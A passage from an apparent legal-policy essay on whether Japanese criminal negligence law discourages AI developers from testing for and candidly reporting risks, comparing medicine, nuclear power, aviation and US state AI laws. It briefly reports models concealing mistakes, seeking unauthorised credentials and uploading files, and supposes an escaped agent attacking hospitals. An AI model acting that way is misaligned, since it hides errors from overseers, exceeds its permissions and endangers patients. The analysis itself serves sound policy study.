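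Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation to stay ignorant of risks is a worse problem for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators can offset it by requiring carmakers and chemical companies to test and report, but in his view AI development has no comparable regime. Most of the expertise is also inside the AI companies, so if they stop looking for poorly understood dangers, such as AI systems that evade human control, few outsiders can look for them instead.

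One of his examples concerns how a company releases a model. A developer can log what users do if they reach the model through its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy and there is no central log. Victims of a cyber attack would then find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the published model. Because causation must be proved, developers have an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. They would have the same incentive in case B, the biological attack, where the prosecution would also depend on such a log.

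Kierans and colleagues argue instead in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure, because it can show that the company found the danger, considered what to do and took reasonable care. They recommend that developers record unexpected abilities discovered during training and the reasons for their safety decisions. They cite research on nuclear companies, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of this kind can reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get.

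They also draw on a study of the Japanese nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The finding supports their case that ignorance is dangerous, but also suggests that a company can find it convenient for years. Their aviation example is weaker evidence of what developers would choose, because regulators require aircraft software makers to document their work.

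An American lawsuit shows how both sides can use a developer's testing record. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and cited its published safety results in its defence.

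The two arguments can be reconciled. A developer that has already tested and repaired its model benefits from being able to prove it. But before testing, a developer doesn't know whether the result will require a minor repair or a year's delay, and one that might refuse to delay has a reason not to test. Kierans and colleagues themselves warn that a company may face legal consequences if it acknowledges catastrophic risks, commits to safety standards and then ignores them. Documentation therefore helps developers that are willing to act on bad news, but those that are unwilling pose the greatest danger to the public.

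### When the penalty is prison

Both works are mainly about civil liability, in which the company pays. It can insure itself, set money aside or treat damages as a cost of business. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. If he decides whether to run a test, he personally bears the added risk of prosecution, while most of the benefit of a safer model goes to strangers. The temptation in the invented example is therefore stronger for him than it would be for a company.

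Prison also has an advantage over damages, which, as Ramakrishnan points out, lose much of their force when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. He imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable release would cause five trillion dollars of damage instead of one trillion. If the company had to pay however careful it had been, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it would have no financial reason to choose the less destructive release. Executives can still go to prison when their company is bankrupt, but Article 211 only partly solves the problem, because its maximum penalty for a single negligent act is the same whether one person dies or thousands do.

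Fear of civil suits might make a company more guarded in everything it publishes, but fear of prosecution under Article 211 should mainly affect test results, incident reports and internal messages about particular models, because criminal negligence requires concrete foreseeability. Those are also the documents that best help others avoid the same accident.

Criminal liability can also give people within a company conflicting interests. A safety researcher who finds a danger protects herself by reporting it in writing, but her report increases the legal risk to the executive who receives it. Fear of prosecution might therefore lead researchers to write more warnings and make executives less willing to read them. A company could respond by sending all such messages through its lawyers, or by telling staff to raise concerns only in meetings.

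Personal liability does not have to discourage investigation. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and officers pay personally for certain catastrophes if their company had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. Hiring them would then reduce an executive's risk of liability. Article 211 has no such rule, but a court could move towards one by treating a failure to test as negligent.

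### What happened after an obstetrician's arrest

The best evidence comes from Japanese medicine. On 17 December 2004, the only obstetrician at Ono Hospital in Fukushima Prefecture delivered a baby by caesarean section. The placenta had grown into the wall of the mother's uterus, and he went on removing it, partly with scissors, while she bled heavily. The hospital kept no stock of blood and had to get it from a centre about an hour away by car. The mother died that evening.

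By most accounts, police began investigating after a committee set up by the prefecture published a report criticising the treatment. They arrested the doctor in February 2006, and prosecutors charged him with professional negligence causing death and with failing to report the death to the police. If that account is right, a report written to explain an accident helped start a criminal case. A developer's lawyers would fear the same result from a candid incident report.

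The Fukushima District Court acquitted him on 20 August 2008, and the prosecutors did not appeal. They had argued that he should have stopped and removed the uterus as soon as he saw that the placenta would not come away. According to the ruling, quoted in Kuroyanagi (2009), *Medical Accidents and the Responsibility of the Medical Community*, the court would punish a doctor for departing from a medical standard only if most doctors in the field followed that standard. The prosecution also had to prove, using a considerable number of comparable clinical cases, that continuing carried a concrete risk and that a better alternative existed. It had offered only some medical literature and one expert's opinion.

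This would reassure a developer whose critics relied on a published paper recommending practices that few companies followed. But the acquittal came two and a half years after the arrest, and doctors had already reacted by then.

Morita (2018), in *Criminal prosecution and physician supply*, measured part of that reaction. The prosecution had made the danger of criminal charges more vivid in Fukushima than elsewhere, so Morita compared the change in the number of doctors there with the change in other prefectures, and with a weighted average of prefectures chosen to resemble Fukushima before the case. The prosecution reduced the number of obstetricians by 13%, and some of them moved to gynaecology, which carries less risk. The effect was concentrated among obstetricians, and the acquittal did not reverse it.

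This supports the assumption in the invented example that people may fear prosecution itself, not only conviction. But it is evidence about who practises obstetrics, not about what doctors write down. The closest equivalent in AI would be researchers leaving work on dangerous abilities to work on safer products. That could indirectly reduce testing, because those who leave might be the ones who know how to do it.

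Starkey and Maeda come closer to measuring reporting. They counted the deaths that doctors reported to the police between 1998 and 2008 and found that the number rose by about 19 a year on average. Most of the increase came between 2000 and 2004, and the number then levelled off. Reports by relatives and others did not increase significantly. The number of cases that police passed to prosecutors also rose, by about nine a year.

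Doctors therefore reported more while prosecutions were increasing, probably because failing to report was also a crime. Japanese law requires doctors to report an unusual death to the police within 24 hours. That duty became widely known after a nurse at Hiroo Hospital in Tokyo mistakenly injected a patient with antiseptic in 1999. The courts convicted the hospital's director as well as the medical staff involved.

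Fear of breaking this law may explain part of the increase, but Starkey and Maeda leave the cause open. Some doctors may have wanted to be good citizens, and others may have faced pressure from families or hospital rules. The number of reports did not obviously fall after the arrest at Ono, but merely reporting that a patient has died is very different from frankly analysing why. Neither study measured whether doctors' notes or accident reviews became less candid.

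Starkey and Maeda also describe harm to patients. Hospitals refused difficult emergency cases, and in thousands of cases a year, more than 11 hospitals turned an ambulance away before one accepted the patient. The most common reason was "difficulty of treatment". Starkey and Maeda connect the refusals with the fear of prosecution, but the figures alone don't show whether hospitals acted out of that fear or honestly judged that they could not treat the patient.

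### Are AI developers disclosing less?

By some measures, AI developers became less open in 2025. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford's general AI report for 2026 gives the same two averages, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), so the report is not a second measurement.

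The fall is partly a result of a harder test. For 2025 the researchers added new indicators, raised the bar for several others and included companies they had never scored before, among them xAI and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Comparing the same company across the two years removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the tougher criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives these changes in points:

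| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Stanford (2025) describes three groups of companies by transparency score, with the top group around 75, the middle group around 35 and the bottom group around 15. A shared fear of prosecution would not easily explain such different results. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives or disincentives common to the industry. This is plausible, though a company with more to hide might also fear prosecution more.

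The index is also a poor measure of the documents that would matter under Article 211. Help Net Security reports that scores were lower for information about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. A company could publish detailed tests of whether its model can help make a weapon and still lose many points for refusing to say where its data came from.

Late or missing system cards are more relevant. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company mentioned legal risk. A simpler explanation that fits both cases is that the companies were competing to release models quickly and treated the paperwork as less urgent.

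Companies have also weakened their safety promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ for safety. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". A lawyer might well advise a company to delete a promise it could later break in public. But when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it cited less careful competitors rather than legal risk.

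The most detailed risk documents disclosed more in 2026, as Anthropic's June card and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack show. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, sought unauthorised credentials, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be separate. OpenAI called the disclosure voluntary and set up a procedure for reporting similar incidents.

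That same week, two members of the US Congress proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for developers who broke a planned ban on artificial superintelligence. OpenAI was therefore publishing evidence against itself while politicians were discussing prison for developers. But the bill would punish breaking a ban rather than negligence, and one company's conduct in one week is weak evidence of how developers would respond to the risk of prosecution. OpenAI may also have thought that disclosure would win it trust, or that the incidents would become public anyway.

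### Competition, security and cost

Competition probably explains much of the secrecy about how companies build their models, since details of their data, computing power and training methods would help rivals. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write that the AI race led developers to become more secretive to gain an advantage and "skirt liability". They discuss liability from disputes over training data, such as copyright claims, and don't connect the secrecy with criminal negligence.

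Security is a better explanation for gaps in reports about dangerous abilities. A full description of how a model broke into a well-protected operating system might help someone repeat the attack. In biological tests, even a list of the steps where a model was useful could guide an attacker. This reason is often genuine, but it is also convenient for developers, because outsiders can't check whether they withheld a page to keep it from terrorists or from prosecutors. A developer could reduce suspicion by showing the full text to an independent evaluator.

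Cost is a less convincing explanation for why the largest companies would write less. Blankvoort and colleagues examined five summaries of training data, a document that European law now requires, and found that four met their standard. Small teams had written some of the best. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. If a small research group can afford to write a summary, so can a leading developer. But testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities costs far more, and a shortage of specialists or time might explain why a company runs fewer tests before a release.

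No published evidence shows that AI developers disclose less because they fear prosecution. Most of them have little reason to fear Japanese prosecutors yet, since their staff live outside Japan. That could change quickly. In Fukushima, one arrest drove doctors out of obstetrics, although the law had not changed.

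## Can the law require or protect candid risk reports?

In the TEPCO case, Justice Kusano suggested that the company's long delay in reporting the 2008 tsunami calculation might itself have supported a charge of negligence. If courts accepted that idea, an executive could commit a crime by hiding a warning, even if the warning was too weak to justify a shutdown.

### Kusano's case against the delay

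Kusano thought TEPCO had a duty to report the calculation promptly, because it was based on an official forecast and a wave of that height could do enormous damage to the plant. In September 2006 the nuclear regulator had also instructed TEPCO to report the results of its safety recheck.

His theory was that a prompt report might have led the minister to order defences, and that the reactors could not have restarted after their regular inspections until these were complete. The Electricity Business Act allowed the minister to order a company to repair or alter a plant that fell below technical standards, or to stop using it temporarily. Inspections came at least every 13 months, so for all the reactors on the 10-metre site to be idle when the tsunami came, the minister would have had to issue the order by about February 2010, some 22 months after TEPCO received the calculation.

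In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected compensation claims that residents had brought against the state. It reasoned that even if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act, sea walls built for the calculated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. Kusano's argument avoids this problem because it relies on the reactors being idle, so it doesn't matter whether the walls would have worked or been built by March 2011.

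The weak point in this argument, as Kusano acknowledged, is that the minister might not have acted promptly. The regulator had earlier been willing to let TEPCO put off dealing with the forecast, which adds to that doubt. Maeda points out that Kusano himself accepted the acquittals and did not think the lower courts needed to have the charge changed.

Even so, prosecutors might find such a charge attractive. Reporting a calculation is far less burdensome than closing a nuclear plant, so courts following their usual reasoning should require it on the basis of a weaker warning. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executives could have foreseen deaths to some degree and that a report would have prevented them.

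### Who could act on a report about AI

Kusano's argument would fail in case A, where an escaped agent disables a hospital's systems, because no Japanese authority can order a halt to an AI test. In the United States, California and New York have each chosen an office to receive reports about dangerous AI incidents, but neither state's frontier AI law lets that office order a developer to stop.

A prosecutor might do better to argue that the developer should have warned people who could protect themselves. Suppose the developer knows that an agent is loose and has been probing hospital networks, but tells nobody for a week. A hospital that received a warning could disconnect vulnerable systems or move patients. The prosecutor would have to prove that a warning would have reached the affected hospital and that its staff would have acted on it in time.

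A system card would not be enough for this purpose. The hospital would need to know which flaw the agent was using and how to recognise it, and a developer might hesitate to publish those details because criminals could use them too. A confidential message to the hospital or to Japan's cybersecurity authorities would avoid that problem.

### When silence becomes the greater risk

A duty to report would also change the incentives of the executive in the invented example. He had a 0.18% chance of prosecution if he tested the model and acted on the result, and a 0.05% chance if he did not test, so silence was safer for him. If the law treated concealment as a ground for prosecution, the chance of a charge after a fatal event might rise to, say, 40%. Without testing and repairs, the chance of such an event is still 1%, so silence would carry a 0.4% chance of prosecution, more than twice the 0.18%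 for candour.

The 40% figure applies only if investigators discover the concealment. If they miss it, the chance of a charge might stay at 5%. Candour would then be safer only if they discovered more than about 37% of concealments, because at that rate both choices carry a risk of roughly 18% (0.37 × 40% + 0.63 × 5%). Protecting employees who speak up and requiring companies to keep records might therefore achieve more than a harsher penalty.

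A duty to report risks has less effect on an executive who never tests for them, so the law would have to require testing as well as reporting.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law, SB 53, followed an expert report that recommended more transparency (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025).

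Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This summary could cover the agent in case A even if the company never meant to release it.

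These rules require testing only indirectly. The developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then follow that description, so it can limit what it has to report by promising less testing.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the current one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the country. The Illinois act's maximum penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

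| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it has happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it has happened |
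| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

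All three laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The summary of Anthropic's June card showed the wrong risk rating for just over two weeks, and an honest mistake like that would probably fall within the exception. The exception would not cover a company that rated a risk "very low" after its own tests had shown otherwise.

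The ban therefore discourages developers from using vague or soothing language out of fear of prosecution. But the million-dollar penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and an executive afraid of prison in Japan might think it worth paying.

California's rules on employees could affect him more. A large developer must let the staff who handle serious safety risks report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not show officers any report that accuses them of wrongdoing. An executive who had received such a report could hardly claim in a Japanese trial that he had never been warned. The Illinois audit might also affect him, because the auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and the findings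 would help a court decide who could have stopped a dangerous test.

### The near misses these laws leave out

The duty to report incidents is mostly limited to cases where harm has already occurred. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by its theft, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring or control. This counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

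In a July 2026 *Lawfare* analysis cited by Slabe, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena found that the state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent entered a hospital's network but had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer, the developer could argue that the 24 hours had not started.

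The Mitsubishi managers were guilty because they knew of earlier wheel failures, none of which had killed anyone. A law that requires reports mainly after deaths would leave out events like these, which are the most useful for preventing the first death and for proving in a Japanese prosecution that executives could have foreseen it.

A Japanese court should give little weight to the word "foreseeable" in the American definition of catastrophic risk. All three states define such a risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that a developer that reports such a risk has called it foreseeable. But the definition covers broad classes of disaster, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a developer can identify a risk of that class without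 knowing the essential steps by which anyone would die.

Prosecutors may learn more from a developer's records than from its published reports. A developer can remove trade secrets and dangerous details before publishing, but must keep the full text for five years. In Japan, prosecutors generally have ten years to bring a charge of professional negligence causing death, so a company could lawfully destroy the removed passages after five years, while a prosecution was still possible.

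Reports sent to state offices are exempt from public-records requests. This keeps them from journalists and competitors, but neither California's law nor New York's stops a court from using them. Japan could also request them under its treaty with the United States on mutual assistance in criminal cases. A developer's lawyer would therefore have good reason to treat anything sent to the Office of Emergency Services as possible evidence.

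### Keeping accident reports out of court

One response is to bar courts from using safety reports, an approach with a long history in aviation. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. The annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless a national authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the damage to future investigations.

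American law gives firmer protection to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which nobody may use as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still use the investigators' factual findings, but not the Board's conclusion about the cause, so they may have to pay experts to reach their own. The rule does not restrict prosecutors' use of the reports in criminal cases.

Japanese courts have protected such reports less. In 1997 a Japan Airlines jet pitched violently while descending towards Nagoya, and a flight attendant died of her injuries about 20 months later. Prosecutors charged the captain with professional negligence. The Nagoya District Court acquitted him in 2004, but it admitted the official accident report as evidence over the objections of pilots who feared that crews would stop speaking openly to investigators.

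Copying the American rule for AI would remove little of the danger that executives fear, because the rule protects the investigation of the accident on trial, while foreseeability depends on what the accused knew beforehand. In case A, the most damaging documents would be reports on earlier escapes. If the law also barred those, an executive who had read a precise warning and ignored it could be tried as though he had never seen it. Prosecutors would lose their best evidence in the cases where the executive was most at fault, and families might never learn that the company had known. A narrower rule could protect the analysis written after a death and leave earlier warnings and computer logs available to the court.

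Japan's medical accident investigation system, which began in October 2015, is meant to prevent further accidents, a purpose separate from criminal investigation. If a patient dies unexpectedly and the death may have resulted from treatment, the hospital must report it to an independent centre, investigate, and explain its findings to the family. The centre does not pass reports to the police, but the law does not stop courts from using a hospital's report. The health ministry has acknowledged that the system cannot override the ordinary rules of evidence.

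Doctors therefore gain little certainty from the system, though victims and prosecutors also lose little. Before it started, the ministry expected 1,300 to 2,000 reports a year. Hospitals have sent roughly 300 to 400. Fear of prosecution may be one reason, but the head of each hospital decides whether a death was unexpected, and there is no penalty for failing to report it. A reporting system for AI that left the same choice to developers might receive few reports of their near misses.

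### Reporting in confidence

Reports of near misses are easier to protect because nobody has died and there is often nothing to prosecute. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension by the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so victims and prosecutors give up almost nothing. The regulator gives up some chances to punish careless pilots but learns about dangers it would otherwise miss.

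Removing names would work less well in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of an agent's unusual escape might identify the company. Other developers could still benefit from a report that explained how the agent escaped without naming the people who approved the test.

If a company reports an escape confidentially and a later escape kills someone, hospitals that never heard about the first could not have prepared for the second. Families and prosecutors might not know that the earlier report existed, though police could still seize the company's own copy if it was in Japan. The law would reduce both problems if it required the regulator to warn people in danger and to tell a court, after a death, whether it had received earlier reports.

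An expert body could also decide which reports reach the police. In 2008 Japan's health ministry drafted a bill under which a medical accident commission would have notified the police only in serious cases, such as marked departures from standard care or falsified records. The government never submitted the bill to parliament. A similar body for AI could refer a developer that concealed repeated escapes to prosecutors, but not one that made an honest mistake. However, victims' families would have to trust experts who might be too sympathetic to the industry.

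An informal promise from prosecutors would be much less reliable. Prosecutors declined to charge the executives of TEPCO and JR West, but panels of citizens overruled them. A developer that shared a candid report on the understanding that prosecutors would not act on it could still find its executives on trial, so protection would have to come from a statute.

### Shields for developers that publish

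Some proposals would protect developers from liability in exchange for disclosure. As introduced, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, which is separate from SB 315) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a transparency report when it released the model.

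The shield would cover only critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer that was negligent but not reckless could have to compensate the victims if its model killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. For critical harms, victims would have to prove recklessness, which requires much stronger evidence of what the company knew.

The bill would also require rather little candour. The protocol would only have to summarise the developer's procedures, and the developer could remove information to protect trade secrets. The developer would not have to meet the publication conditions if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated, which would give it a reason not to look hard for differences.

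Such a shield would not bind a Japanese prosecutor. Even if Japan copied it, it would not fit Article 211 well, because it protects the developer, while Article 211 applies to individuals. Japan would have to extend the protection to executives and replace the term "recklessly", since Japanese law has no separate category of recklessness between negligence and conditional intent. If executives were liable only for intentional harm, prosecutors could no longer charge them with negligence. Prosecutors could still bring some charges if Japan kept liability for gross negligence, but executives would then still have some reason to fear that their own records would be used against them.

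Certification could achieve a similar result. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a 2025 version of California's SB 813 under which private organisations would certify AI systems and certified developers would have a defence against certain civil claims. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. The announcement does not establish that the defence survived, so the 2025 version is better treated as an example of legal protection than as current California law.

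Under such a shield, victims would bear much of the loss from a certifier's mistake. If developers could also choose and pay their certifiers, they would have reason to prefer lenient ones. The defence covered only civil claims, so prosecutors could still bring charges. But a certificate might help an executive on trial in Japan, because he could say that independent experts had examined the model and found it acceptable.

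Strict liability could encourage candour without taking compensation from victims. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. Like SB 3444, it uses a threshold of 100 deaths, but it applies the opposite rule. Victims would not have to prove what the company knew, so a frank record would add less to its civil liability. They would still have to prove causation, and a developer might avoid keeping logs that could help them do so. The bill leaves other law in place, so executives would still fear prosecution.

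Slabe's proposed offence would make documentation more valuable in a criminal trial. If prosecutors proved that a company's AI system had caused serious harm, the company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, which would be hard without records. Japanese courts already apply a similar rule when a statute punishes an employer for an employee's offence. They presume that the employer was at fault unless it proves that it took proper care in choosing and supervising the employee. Victims and prosecutors would lose nothing from Slabe's offence, but extending its burden of proof to individuals facing prison would be much harder to justify.

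### Can Japan force people to report on themselves?

Article 38 of Japan's Constitution provides that no one can be compelled to testify against himself. A law that required an executive to report his own negligence would conflict with this right, but the Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory reports that increase the reporter's risk of prosecution.

In 1962 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring drivers to report accidents to the police. Drivers had to give the time and place, the number of casualties and the damage, which the police needed to help the injured and restore traffic. The court held that drivers did not have to report the cause or anything else that might make them criminally liable.

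The court extended this reasoning in April 2004, in the case of the patient who died after an injection of antiseptic at Hiroo Hospital. It held that a doctor who examines a body and finds something unusual must report it to the police, even if he might be charged with professional negligence over the death. He did not have to explain his own part in what happened in the report. The court added that a medical licence brings special privileges and responsibilities, and that some disadvantage to the doctor was a reasonable burden.

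A Japanese law could probably require developers to report an agent's escape, including when it happened, which systems the agent had entered and whether it was still active. Hospitals would need those facts urgently. The argument from licensing would be weaker, since Japan does not license AI developers. Requiring an executive to explain why he approved the test, and what he had known about earlier escapes, would be much harder to defend, although other developers might learn most from that explanation.

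The law could partly avoid this problem by placing the duty on the company and allowing it to assign the report to someone who had no part in the decision. That person would be reporting on colleagues, and Article 38 protects people only from incriminating themselves. The right also does not cover existing emails and test results, which police can seize with a warrant. The problem would remain if only the executives knew why they had made the decision.

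A statute could instead compel the full explanation and forbid prosecutors to use it against the person who gave it. The Lockheed bribery case shows why this would need legislation. Executives of the American aircraft company testified in the United States after the Japanese authorities promised not to prosecute them. In 1995 Japan's Supreme Court refused to admit the transcripts as evidence because Japanese law did not then provide for immunity, though it said the Constitution did not forbid such a system. Japan introduced immunity for court witnesses in 2018 but has not extended it to safety reports.

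This kind of immunity would let families learn why their relatives died. Prosecutors could not use the executive's account or any evidence they found by following it up. To convict him, they would have to show that their evidence came from other sources, such as logs, messages and colleagues' testimony. They could protect their case by securing that evidence before he wrote his report, but another hospital might need his explanation sooner.
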